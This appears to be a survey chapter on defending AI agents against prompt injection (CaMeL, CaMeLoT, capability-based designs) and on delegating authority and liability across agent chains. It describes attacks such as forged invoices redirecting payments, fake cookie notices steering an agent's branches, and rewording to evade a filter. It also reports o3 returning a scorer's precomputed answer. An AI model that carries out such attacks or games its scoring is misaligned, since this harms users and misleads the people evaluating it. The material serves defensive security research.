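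*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", a Google DeepMind design meant to stop an AI agent from being turned against its user. CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to split an agent between two language models. One has tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

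CaMeL's planning model receives only Alice's request and descriptions of the available tools. It responds with a short program in a restricted form of Python. For "Pay Bob's latest invoice", simplified, the program might be:

```
message = find_latest_email(sender = "Bob", about = "invoice")

invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the amount due and the account number", message,
    format = {amount, account})

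send_payment(invoice.amount, invoice.account)
```

An interpreter, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, then runs this line by line:

1. It fetches the message and attaches a label recording where the message came from and who may read it.
2. It passes the message to the second model, called the quarantined model, which has to return an amount and an account number in a fixed format.
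3. It labels both values as coming from the message, because the model worked them out from it.
4. Before making the payment, it runs a policy that checks the labels on the amount and the account number.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as small Python functions. Each receives the proposed action, its inputs and their labels, and either allows the action or refuses it with a reason. A policy for payments might look like this:

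```
policy for send_payment(amount, account):
    if account came only from the user or her saved contacts:   allow
    otherwise:   refuse, or ask the user
```

Suppose Mallet forges a message from Bob that contains an instruction to empty Alice's account. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no payment tool. The planning model never receives the instruction, so the program stays the same.

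Mallet can do better by getting the quarantined model to return his account number instead of Bob's. The program would then make an ordinary payment to the wrong person. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness in Willison's original pattern, and CaMeL's labels are meant to fix it. The false account number is still labeled as coming from an email, so the policy stops the payment.

The genuine invoice has the same kind of label, so Alice has to approve that payment too. She may not recognize Bob's account number, and if the agent asks about every payment, she may start clicking "yes" without reading. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Somebody also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, a limitation Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged.

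### Labels and object capabilities

CaMeL uses the word "capability" for the labels on data. A label on an account number is a record that the interpreter checks before acting. Unlike an object capability, it doesn't let anyone do anything. The planning model's program can name any tool the model has been told about, much as a program under an access list can name any file.

This method of tracking data is called information-flow control in security research. It still solves part of Hardy's problem, because CaMeL's interpreter records where every value came from, which the Tymshare compiler could not do.

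Labels and object capabilities have complementary weaknesses. Labels record what influenced a value, so they can catch some of the indirect attacks that, as Rajani and colleagues proved, capabilities don't stop. But labels protect Alice only if every action goes through the interpreter and somebody has written a suitable policy for it, whereas a tool that the agent never received doesn't need a policy.

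### What the tests found

In the latest version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL's use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with GPT-4o. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

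Other researchers have confirmed the protection but found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the competing system the authors were proposing, completed 59. The results that Ma and colleagues obtained with the benchmark's fixed attacks, converted here from percentages to counts, show a similar loss:

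| Model | Successful attacks of 389, undefended | With CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed of 57, undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 196 | 1 | 36 | 16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 88 | 3 | 51 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 23 |

The Claude model already resisted almost every fixed attack without CaMeL. Adding CaMeL blocked no more attacks, and the model completed 17 fewer tasks. The case for using CaMeL with that model therefore depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

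Ma and colleagues also built an attacker that rewrites its planted text according to which earlier attempts worked. With GPT-4o-mini, the rewriting raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a filter that deletes sentences resembling instructions, from zero to 28 percent. The new text looked like ordinary data, so PIGuard left it in. Rewording gives little advantage against CaMeL, because its checks depend on where a value came from, not how the text reads.

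These were mostly small models, and CaMeL's planning model has to write a complete program without seeing any of the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models handle this better. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by an average of only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures measure only the effect of planning in advance.

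### Influencing the plan without changing it

Because CaMeL plans in advance, the agent can take only steps the planner wrote, a property called control-flow integrity. But a plan can contain branches, and untrusted text can influence which branch the program takes.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear. An average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. One branch might be "if there is a cookie notice, dismiss it". An attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, the quarantined model identifies it as one, and the agent follows its plan and clicks through to the attacker's website.

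Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried to prevent it by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and by asking a second model to check the first, but neither method was reliable. Branch steering is the kind of indirect influence that Rajani and colleagues' theorem describes. CaMeL's policies are also difficult to apply here, because the same instruction to click at a point on the screen could close a notice or confirm a purchase.

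The labels themselves can miss indirect influence. Suppose Alice's contacts list two accounts for Bob, and a plan includes these lines:

```
account = bob_old_account
if message_says_he_changed_banks:
    account = bob_new_account
```

If the message doesn't mention a change, the program skips the last line and `account` keeps its trusted label, even though the message determined which account would receive the money. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby and colleagues found this kind of gap in CaMeL's interpreter, and that their own extension of CaMeL inherits it.

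That extension deals with a different gap, which appears when one CaMeL agent calls another. In the demonstration, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, and a coordinating agent asked a third agent to send a summary of them to Julie. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The third agent's planner treated the whole request, including the summary, as coming from its user, so it added a step that sent the details to the attacker, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The extension, called multi-CaMeL, puts instructions and data in separate parts of the request and hides the data from the receiving planner. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with ordinary CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL.

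CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues designed, checks the entire plan before the agent does anything. It converts the program into a diagram of every state the program could reach and tests rules against every path. One of its rules for payments is:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step of every path", and "tainted" means that a value comes from untrusted material. The rule forbids any plan that might take a payment's recipient or amount from untrusted text. It would reject the plan for Bob's invoice before the agent opened Alice's mail. CaMeLoT then reports the problem to the planner, which can try again, perhaps with a plan that looks up Bob in Alice's contacts and asks her to confirm the amount. Because the check must cover any number of loop repetitions, it sometimes rejects safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values can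 only be checked when the program runs.

It isn't obvious what a proof of an agent's security should establish. If untrusted text were allowed no effect, Alice's agent couldn't read her the invoice. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and safeguards but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one would also leak. This definition distinguishes harm caused by obeying planted text from harm already in the plan. If Alice approves a plan that sends her bank statements to the wrong person, both agents leak them, so that leak doesn't make the real agent insecure under the definition. Dongol used proof-checking software to prove or refute this property for several designs, including ones with spending limits, user approvals and two models.

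### Agents that hold references

Some 2026 designs use object capabilities in Miller's sense. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent write its actions as code in the programming language Scala. The objects are files, network connections and other tools. The compiler tracks which references to these objects each piece of code holds, and rejects code that breaks the rules before any of it runs.

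This lets an agent work on confidential text without being able to send it anywhere. The system wraps the text in a container that accepts only functions holding no references. In simplified form:

```
secret = read_classified("contract")

secret.map(text => summarize(text))             accepted
secret.map(text => { send(text); text })        rejected
```

The first function can only compute a result, which stays inside the container until someone with permission opens it. The second holds a reference to `send`, so the compiler rejects it. A model that has read a planted instruction can write any code, but the compiler applies the same check to it. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in performance.

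Capabilities are meant to limit what planted text can make the agent do, not to stop the text from influencing the model. If Alice gives the agent a reference that can pay anyone, code that pays Mallet will pass the check. The user also has to trust the compiler and the library that provides the tools.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, a related project from the same university in Lausanne, treat each use of a model as a blank in a program. When the program reaches the blank, the model writes code to fill it, and that code can use only what is available at that point. Alice's software could keep reading and paying apart like this:

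```
function readAmount(message):
    return agent[Amount]("Find the amount due in this message")

bobPayment.pay(readAmount(message))
```

Here `bobPayment` is the forwarder that can pay Bob up to $100. If the surrounding program doesn't give `readAmount` access to it, the model that reads the message can't use it. That model can only return an amount, and a false amount can cost Alice at most $100, all of which goes to Bob. This is close to Miller's isolated objects, with a language model inside one of them.

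LACUNA also accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. If a model writes one line that subtracts $50 from a balance and a second, invalid line, the balance doesn't change. With a capable model, the system solved 76.0 percent of 392 customer-service tasks, about the same as an ordinary agent. That result measures usefulness, not how well the system withstands attacks.

Neither design requires a complete plan in advance, so the agent can look at one result before deciding what to do next. This probably explains why their reported losses are smaller than CaMeL's. But Alice depends more heavily on somebody having chosen the right references.

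### Limits outside the model

Engineers who run agents for companies have reached similar conclusions. *The Agent Access Model*, a paper by Silverlock from the network company Cloudflare, argues that rules belong in the network and in the software that carries out an agent's actions. It says the prompt should only state what the user wants, because an agent can be talked out of rules written there.

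In this model, a person defines the most that a type of task may do, for example reading three database tables for ten minutes. Once the agent has started, its authority can shrink but never grow, so it can't negotiate for more. This avoids the weakness in Semgrep's proposal. Silverlock gives the example of an agent that compares a payment company's report with a firm's own ledgers. Before the agent receives protected data, the system cuts off the agent's access to the payment company and to outside support, but still lets it post a short summary to the finance team. If any part of the system fails to confirm the new restrictions, the agent doesn't get the data.

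The same method would help with Alice's mail. Once the agent had opened her inbox, it could no longer contact an unknown address, whatever instructions the messages contained. Silverlock concedes that broad restrictions will also block harmless actions, and it presents the architecture without test results.

### Which tasks lose the most

The losses are largest when the agent has to read something before it knows what to do. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the agent must learn from text outside the user's request. In a fully specified task, the request contains everything the agent needs, as in "change my address to" followed by the address. In others, the user names the action but the agent has to find a detail, such as the amount on a bill. A few leave the action open, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list" with a link to a web page.

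An agent is more useful when a request leaves more for it to decide, but it is also easier to attack. In tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash without defenses, fixed attacks succeeded in 36 percent of cases when the task was fully specified, 55 percent when a detail was missing, and 83 percent when the action was left open, although there were only 24 cases of the last kind.

The same researchers' results for CaMeL can be broken down by type of work:

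| Type of work | Fully specified tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5, undefended and with CaMeL | DeepSeek v4 Flash, undefended and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 13 of 20 | 11 and 11 | 16 and 12 |
| Banking | 4 of 16 | 9 and 7 | 15 and 6 |
| Workplace chat | 0 of 21 | 20 and 5 | 20 and 4 |

Performance fell most on chat tasks, such as inviting a colleague whose email address is on her website or adding people to channels named in somebody else's message. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also completed fewer travel tasks, dropping from 12 to 5.

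Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures occurred because the agent committed to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes a result showed that the task needed a step that the plan didn't include. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the rest of the plan ran as if the data were correct.

The same difficulty is greater in computer use. Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL keeps up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance there, using 1.88 times as many tokens. That figure is based on five attempts at each task, but someone booking a flight usually can't try five times and keep the best result. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the CaMeL version solved 62 in five attempts but only 31 on the first.

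AgentDyn is a benchmark of more open-ended shopping, programming and everyday tasks. In its creators' tests, CaMeL completed none of them with any model. Ma and colleagues cite this result but didn't rerun CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new policies for each set of tools. CaMeL's score of zero may therefore partly reflect missing policies. Progent, which had only slightly reduced task completion on AgentDojo, completed fewer than 7 percent of AgentDyn's tasks.

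ROPE, a less restrictive system that shares several authors with AutoDojo, lets the agent choose its steps and checks only where sensitive details, such as a payee, came from. On AgentDyn, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 43 percent of tasks with ROPE and 47 percent with no defense. About 2 percent of fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE on that benchmark, but 15 percent succeeded on AgentDojo's chat tasks with the same model.

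Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who openly accept this tradeoff. Their designs deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". Under these designs, Alice's agent can fetch and summarize her to-do list, but if the list contains "pay the plumber", she has to make that request herself.

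## When authority passes through several agents, who answers for its misuse?

Suppose Alice gives a booking agent $500 for a trip to Lisbon. The booking agent hands the hotel search to another company's agent, which books a room for the wrong week. Alice has lost money through a program she has never heard of, and she wants to know who should pay her back.

Szabo's essay comparing legal remedies with self-enforcing mechanisms drew on contract law's long history of dealing with subcontractors. He pointed out that people assign rights but delegate duties. If Bob owes Alice $100 and she assigns the debt to Carol, Carol gains the right to the money and Alice loses it. If Bob has promised to paint Alice's fence and delegates the job to Ted, Bob becomes a surety, meaning he must answer for the job if Ted doesn't do it. Alice can usually assign her right without asking Bob, but Bob needs her permission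 to delegate most duties.

Computer security uses the single word "authority" for both rights and duties, and so loses the contract-law rule that someone who passes on a duty stays responsible for it. Szabo gives the example of a program with access to a mail server. Its authority includes a right to send mail and a duty not to send spam, though neither is a legal one. If the program passes its access to somebody who sends a million advertisements, a server that checks only for valid access can't identify who is responsible. Under the contract-law rule, the first holder would be responsible for what every later holder did.

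Some kinds of authority don't need to be tracked. Someone given a megabyte of disk space can fill it with anything without harming the system, so there is no duty to enforce. Szabo suggested designing more services to work like disk space. Alice's $500 limit partly does this, since nobody in the chain can spend more, but it doesn't help if an agent books the wrong week or leaks her passport number.

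Szabo traced the computing sense of "authority" to the law of master and servant, which deals with how a master controls the power he gives a servant. In this model nobody questions the master. That suits an army or a company, although it leaves the people at the top, such as an administrator with the master password, unaccountable. The model is a poor fit for parties who distrust each other, as contract law assumes they do. It fits Alice and her own agent fairly well, but not the two companies whose agents are spending her money.

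### Recording who did what

Capabilities seem to make it harder to assign responsibility for misuse, because anyone who holds one can use it without an identity check. In 2007, *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, by Miller, Donnelley and Karp, described this as the one old criticism of capabilities that still lacked an answer, and proposed a protocol called Horton to address it.

Say Carol runs a wiki and Alice can edit one of its pages. Alice's requests pass through two forwarding objects. The one on Alice's side is labeled "Carol", and Alice can use it to log her requests to Carol or to stop dealing with her. The one on Carol's side is labeled "Alice", and Carol can use it to log Alice's requests or to stop accepting them. A similar pair connects Alice to Bob.

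Now Alice wants Bob to edit the page too. If she shares her own access, Carol's log will attribute all of Bob's edits to Alice. Horton gives Bob a separate connection:

1. Alice's forwarder asks Carol to create access for Bob.
2. Carol creates a new forwarder to the page and labels it "Bob".
3. Carol seals it in a package that only Bob can open, and gives the package to Alice.
4. Alice sends Bob the package, along with Carol's identity.
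5. Bob opens the package with Carol's help, and adds a forwarder on his own side with the label "Carol".

Bob's edits now reach Carol without passing through Alice. If he vandalizes the page, Carol can restore an earlier version and shut off the forwarder labelled "Bob", and Alice keeps her access. Carol can restore the page because she had already limited what editors could do, so that only she can alter its history.

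If Carol gave Alice the new forwarder unsealed, Alice could vandalize the page through it and Bob would get the blame. If Carol sealed the forwarder so that only Bob could open it, Alice could still replace the package with one containing a fake forwarder, because anyone can seal a package for Bob. Bob would then blame Carol for the bad service. So the package contains only a way to contact Carol. Bob prepares an empty slot, seals the means of filling it so that only Carol can use it, and uses that contact to send it to her. Whatever then appears in the slot must have come from Carol.

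Carol may not know at first whether Bob is a separate person or a false name for Alice. Until she learns that he is independent, it makes sense for her to hold Alice responsible, an arrangement close to Szabo's surety. After that, Miller and colleagues let her blame Bob instead.

Horton's logs are also meant for the people who keep them. Carol can use hers to decide whose access to shut off, but it would be weak evidence in court. She could write anything in it, and the protocol is deliberately designed not to give her proof that would convince an outsider. Alice also doesn't have to use Horton. If she gives Bob her own access instead, Carol will blame her for what he does.

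### A budget that can only shrink

Horton connects live objects, but most online services use tokens, which are strings of data that a program sends with each request. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) described a token that any holder can restrict further before passing it on, without contacting the service that issued it.

A macaroon depends on a keyed hash, a function that turns a key and a message into a short signature. Nobody can compute the signature without the key, or work backwards from the signature to the key. Real systems use a standard function called HMAC. A toy version is enough to follow the steps by hand:

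h(key, message) = (key + message)² mod 997

"Mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose Alice's bank issues token number 7 for her account and keeps a secret key for it, 421. Alice adds a $500 limit and gives the token to the booking agent, which adds a $200 limit and gives it to the hotel agent.

| Holder | What the token contains | Calculation | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Token 7 | (421 + 7)² mod 997 | 733 |
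| Booking agent | Token 7, at most $500 | (733 + 500)² mod 997 | 861 |
| Hotel agent | Token 7, at most $500, at most $200 | (861 + 200)² mod 997 | 108 |

Each signature becomes the key for the next one, and a token includes only the last signature. When the hotel agent tries to pay for a $180 room, the bank starts from 421, repeats the three calculations and gets 108, which matches the signature in the token. It then checks the payment against both limits and allows it, but it would refuse a $260 payment.

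Suppose the hotel agent deletes the $200 limit. The signature for the remaining text is 861, but the agent has only 108. If it changes $200 to $400, it needs (861 + 400)² mod 997, which also requires knowing 861. Adding a line that says "at most $1,000" doesn't raise the limit, because every limit has to hold. The agent can add a stricter limit, though. A new $50 limit gives the signature (108 + 50)² mod 997, or 39, which the bank will accept.

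These numbers are small enough that the agent could find 861 by trying every possibility, but real HMAC signatures have far too many possible values for that. López-Alt (2013) formalized the argument in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, and Birgisson and colleagues credit her with complete security proofs for three versions of the design.

The chain of hashes doesn't track total spending. If the booking agent gives ten hotel agents a $200 token each, every token is valid, and the agents could spend $2,000 between them. To enforce Alice's $500 budget, the bank has to keep a running total for token 7. Miller's purses avoid this problem because money leaves one purse when it enters another, whereas anyone holding a macaroon can copy it.

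The token also doesn't identify who added each limit. The bank can see that somebody restricted the hotel agent to $200, but not that it was the booking agent. Only the bank can check the signature, because checking it requires the key 421, and anyone who knew the key could create tokens without limits. A hotel that receives the token therefore has to ask the bank whether it is genuine.

Signed certificates solve both problems but require more computation. Each holder signs the next grant with a private key, so anyone with the matching public keys can check the whole chain and see which key signed each grant. In the email discussion *A thought on principals* (2025), Alan Karp, one of Horton's designers, wrote that assigning responsibility is "more direct" with certificates than with object references.

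### Why cancelling is harder than narrowing

The booking agent can narrow its token instantly, but it can't recall the one it gave to the hotel agent. The hotel agent may have copied it, so someone has to tell the bank to stop accepting it.

The simplest method is for the bank to delete its key for token 7, which cancels every token in the table, including Alice's. To cancel only the hotel agent's token, the bank can keep a list of cancelled tokens and check it before every payment. The booking agent can instead add an expiry time of a few minutes and issue replacements for as long as it is satisfied. It can also require each payment to come with a fresh approval from another service, such as one Alice controls. The token stops working when that service stops giving approvals.

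Short lifetimes are practical because macaroons require little computation. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC calculation took about 3 millionths of a second, compared with about 460 for a common kind of public-key signature.

All these methods require somebody to be online. *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), written for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on standards for online identity, compares the main designs. In some of them, agents can pass authority along without a network connection, but in every one, a party has to reach another computer to cancel a permission or learn of a cancellation. Even then, a payment and its cancellation can be in transit at the same time, a race that Bucci's draft for the same foundation, *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, describes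 as unavoidable.

### Adding agents to existing logins

Most websites already have a way to delegate access. A standard called OAuth lets people give Slack access to their Google calendar, for example, without sharing a password. Slack gets a token from Google and presents it with each request.

OAuth works less well for a chain of agents. Zagidulin and Caballero describe people pasting their own tokens into an agent's instructions, so the service can't tell the agent from the person or cut off the agent without cutting off the person too. Deville's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* gives an example in which 100 employees each use three AI products and each product starts ten agents a day, so 3,000 agents a day act under 100 names. When private data turns up in a public GitHub repository, the log records only whose account was used.

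South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed keeping OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, with three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and may describe its limitations. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A hotel's website could then confirm that it was dealing with an agent, that the agent was acting for Alice, and that she had authorized the booking.

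They don't consider a written instruction to the agent reliable enough by itself, for much the same reasons that led to CaMeL. Instead, they would let Alice describe the limits in ordinary language and have a language model translate her description into formal rules. She would check the rules, and conventional software would enforce them. But Alice might miss a mistake in the translation, especially if the rules are long.

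These standards are attractive mainly because websites already support them. However, Alice may have to sign in separately for every service her agents use, and the login provider, such as Google or Facebook, can see which services those are. South and colleagues suggest that signed credentials that don't depend on one provider would protect privacy better, but the software for them is less mature.

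A newer draft standard, AAuth, comes from someone who helped write OAuth and concluded that it was a poor fit for agents. A server that represents Alice keeps a record of each "mission" and evaluates every new request against it. When one agent calls on another, the second may receive authority that the first never had, if the server decides that the mission justifies it. The draft presents this as more flexible than a rule that authority can only shrink. It also makes Alice's protection depend on the server's judgment instead of a calculation like the one a macaroon uses.

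| Method | Who has to take part when authority is passed on | Can the new agent get more than the old one had? | Where the names are recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horton | The giver, the recipient and the resource's owner | No | Each party's own log |
| Macaroon | The giver | No | Nowhere, unless a limit requires it |
| Signed certificates | The giver | No | The token itself, as keys |
| OAuth | The giver and a central server | The server decides | The server's log |
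| AAuth | The giver and the user's server | Sometimes | The server's log |

Zagidulin and Caballero object to any token that works for whoever holds it, because a clever prompt can get an agent to leak secrets, and tokens tend to end up in logs and in the text that agents read. They recommend tying each token to a private key and keeping the key in a separate, more predictable program that signs on the agent's behalf. A macaroon can be tied to a key by adding a condition that requires a signature from that key, but the hotel agent's macaroon has no such condition.

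### Making each agent answer for the next

Good records show Alice which agent made the mistake, but not who owes her the money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, applies a rule much like Szabo's surety. If agent A hires B and B hires C, B answers to A for everything, including C's mistakes, and has to recover its loss from C. Alice would claim against the booking agent, which couldn't excuse itself by blaming the hotel agent.

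Checking works the same way. A can't easily inspect C, with which it has no agreement. So B checks C's work and signs a statement about it, and A checks that B did this properly. The paper also proposes restricting authority at every step, and suggests using tokens based on macaroons to do it. One of its examples is a token that gives read-only access to a single project folder.

They expect responsibility to fade in long chains, because nobody can reasonably ask Alice to audit the fifth agent down. Their remedy is a "liability firebreak", a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Irreversible tasks, such as a financial trade, would need stricter firebreaks than drafting an email.

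To back these promises, an agent would put down a deposit before starting work. The client could challenge the result within a set period by matching the deposit, and a panel of human experts or AI agents would settle any dispute that software couldn't. This is the split contract again, with a stake on each side. The paper's sample bid offers to do a $5 job with a deposit of 50 cents. That might discourage careless work, but it would cover little of the cost of replacing a $180 hotel room, and the harm an agent can do often has little to do with its fee.

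The larger difficulty is that an agent can lose only what somebody deposits for it. As Bucci puts it, nobody can sanction an agent for misdeeds, only the person or institution behind it. "B is liable" therefore has to mean that B's operator is liable, and the records have to lead to that operator. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) applies this by separating ownership from delegation in its design. Ownership binds the agent to the human responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent temporary permission to act, which the user can revoke early.

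Tomašev and colleagues warn against solving the problem by adding a person who takes the blame without real control, a role researchers call a "moral crumple zone". Alice would be in this position if the booking agent sent her sixty approval requests in an afternoon and its operator then pointed out that she had approved the wrong week. A firebreak that stops to ask her can easily become another such request. The proposal includes no trial of this, so we don't know how many agents would accept the first option and how many would keep asking.

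### Are capabilities enough?

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's publications favour capabilities but also argue that they aren't enough on their own. Deville gives an example from Nicola Gallo, who co-chairs the foundation's working group on AI agents. Alice's agent books a rental car to match a flight, and then the flight becomes unavailable. The agent needs to cancel the car, but Alice couldn't have granted permission to cancel that booking when she started the agent, because the booking didn't exist yet. Permission to cancel any booking would have been too broad.

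Deville's solution is for the rental company to issue a new credential when it accepts the booking. The credential allows only the agent that made the booking to cancel it, and only until pickup. This looks sensible, but it is less of a departure from capabilities than Deville suggests. Objects in Miller's systems routinely return new capabilities as they work. A purse, for example, can create another purse. The rental example is a good argument against choosing every permission in advance, which capabilities don't require. The credential does add a check on the agent's identity, so a thief couldn't use it.

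Dmitri Zagidulin raises a stronger objection, which he calls the patchwork problem. One source may give an agent permission to read and another may give it permission to write, and the agent may combine the two in a way that neither source intended. For instance, one client might let an agent read confidential plans while another lets it post to a public website. Each permission is narrow, and neither client can see the other's. If the agent has a stable identity, the clients have a chance of discovering that they are using the same one, but the agent can still publish the plans. Using a separate agent for each job would prevent that.

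Records can also fail to connect a permission with what someone did under it. Bucci describes a real system that signed the permission and the request as two separate documents. An attacker took a valid permission and attached a different request to it. The fix was to cover both with one signature. In the same draft, Bucci asks what should happen if the person behind an agent falls ill or can no longer make decisions. The token stays valid, and the agent carries on. People prepare for this with powers of attorney, but according to Bucci, current standards give a system no way to detect that the person has become incapacitated.

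Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that forbidding agents to delegate at all, a popular precaution, backfires. Suppose someone has permission to read and update a database and wants to search it with a program they don't entirely trust. It would be safest to give the program a read-only token. If the rules forbid that, the person may well give it their own token, and the program can then change the data in their name. The database's owner has less security and can't tell who did what, because two parties are using one credential.

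Limiting the length of a delegation chain causes similar problems. A three-step limit may suit a supplier now but break its service later, when the supplier adds a security check the client doesn't know about. No technical rule can fully prevent delegation, because a holder of authority can always carry out requests on someone else's behalf.

Karp would replace the ban with a request, "Please do not delegate", and ask anyone who ignores it to record a reason. This is closer to contract law than the ban is. A clause against subcontracting makes Bob answerable if he sends Ted to paint the fence, but doesn't physically stop him from doing so. The request relies on people wanting to comply, however, and Karp's evidence is his experience as a consultant with human users. A language model can write a plausible reason for anything, so somebody would have to read the log and be able to hold the agent's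 operator responsible.

### Who is liable in law

The law of agency decides when one person, the principal, answers for the acts of another who represents them. Its rule of apparent authority makes a principal liable for acts that a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission to do. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how the doctrine will adapt to software that learns and acts by itself.

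Tribunals have had little trouble assigning responsibility when the company that runs the software deals directly with the victim. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded the customer about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that spent money.

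California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was more at fault. Software suppliers may face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal judge ruled in 2024 that job applicants could sue a company whose software screened them for employers, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling let the case go ahead without deciding who should win.

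The European Union's revised product liability rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. They apply to injury, property damage and data loss, but not to purely financial losses like Alice's. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

For the booking itself, the most relevant American law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted. It lets programs form a binding contract even if no human reviewed what they did. It also offers some relief to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program and gets no chance to correct it. Alice made no such mistake, because software acting for her chose the wrong week.

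The hotel can therefore probably hold Alice to the booking, which was within the limits she and the booking agent had set. If the hotel agent had tried to book a $900 suite, the limits in its token would have made it hard for the hotel to claim that it reasonably believed Alice had agreed. She can try to recover her $180 from the booking company, subject to any exclusions in its terms of service. None of these laws sets out how the booking company and the hotel agent's operator divide the loss. That depends on the contract between them, and if their agents found each other on an open market, there may be no contract that covers it.

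## What can still go wrong when an agent holds only the authority it needs?

Least authority limits how much harm an AI agent can do, but harm can still happen in three ways. The agent can misuse authority it needs. Someone may have given it more authority than the task requires, because tasks are hard to specify and people approve requests without reading them. Or the software and hardware that enforce the limits may have a flaw, which a capable agent might find for itself.

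### Bad decisions within the limits

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. According to Anthropic's account, *Project Vend*, the model sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Newer models later ran the shop more profitably.

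The agent had permission to set prices, so nobody had to get past an access control to cause these losses. Szabo's vending machine can't lose money this way because it has no discretion over the price, but an agent without discretion would be of little use as a shopkeeper.

Access rules can't make up for poor judgment. Suppose Alice's agent may pay Bob, the plumber, up to $100 for each job he finishes. A request to pay him $80 looks the same whether he fixed the tap or never came. Any rule that decides from the request alone has to allow both payments or refuse both. Telling them apart requires evidence that Bob did the work, so this is Szabo's problem of verifiability again.

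A limit on each payment caps the loss from any one of them, but small losses can add up. An agent that pays 200 invoices a month, with a limit of $100 on each, can waste $20,000 a month without breaking a rule. So Alice also needs a monthly limit, set close to what she normally spends.

Such a limit is harder to set for an agent that edits code, because one bad line can do as much damage as a thousand. Some misconduct by coding agents does depend on access they don't need. In 2025, METR, an organization that tests AI models, described a case in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a faster program. Instead, the model found the correct answer the scoring program had already computed and returned that. Running the scoring program on a separate machine would have prevented this, but it wouldn't stop an agent from writing a program that passes every test and fails in all the situations the tests don't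 cover.

Silverlock concedes something similar about the agent that checks a firm's ledgers. Cutting off its outside contacts doesn't prove that the summary it is still allowed to post is safe.

### Grants that are too wide

Even programmers often misjudge what their own software needs. In 2011 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues examined 940 Android apps and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't use. Alice knows far less about which permissions her agent will need to plan a trip than those programmers knew about their apps.

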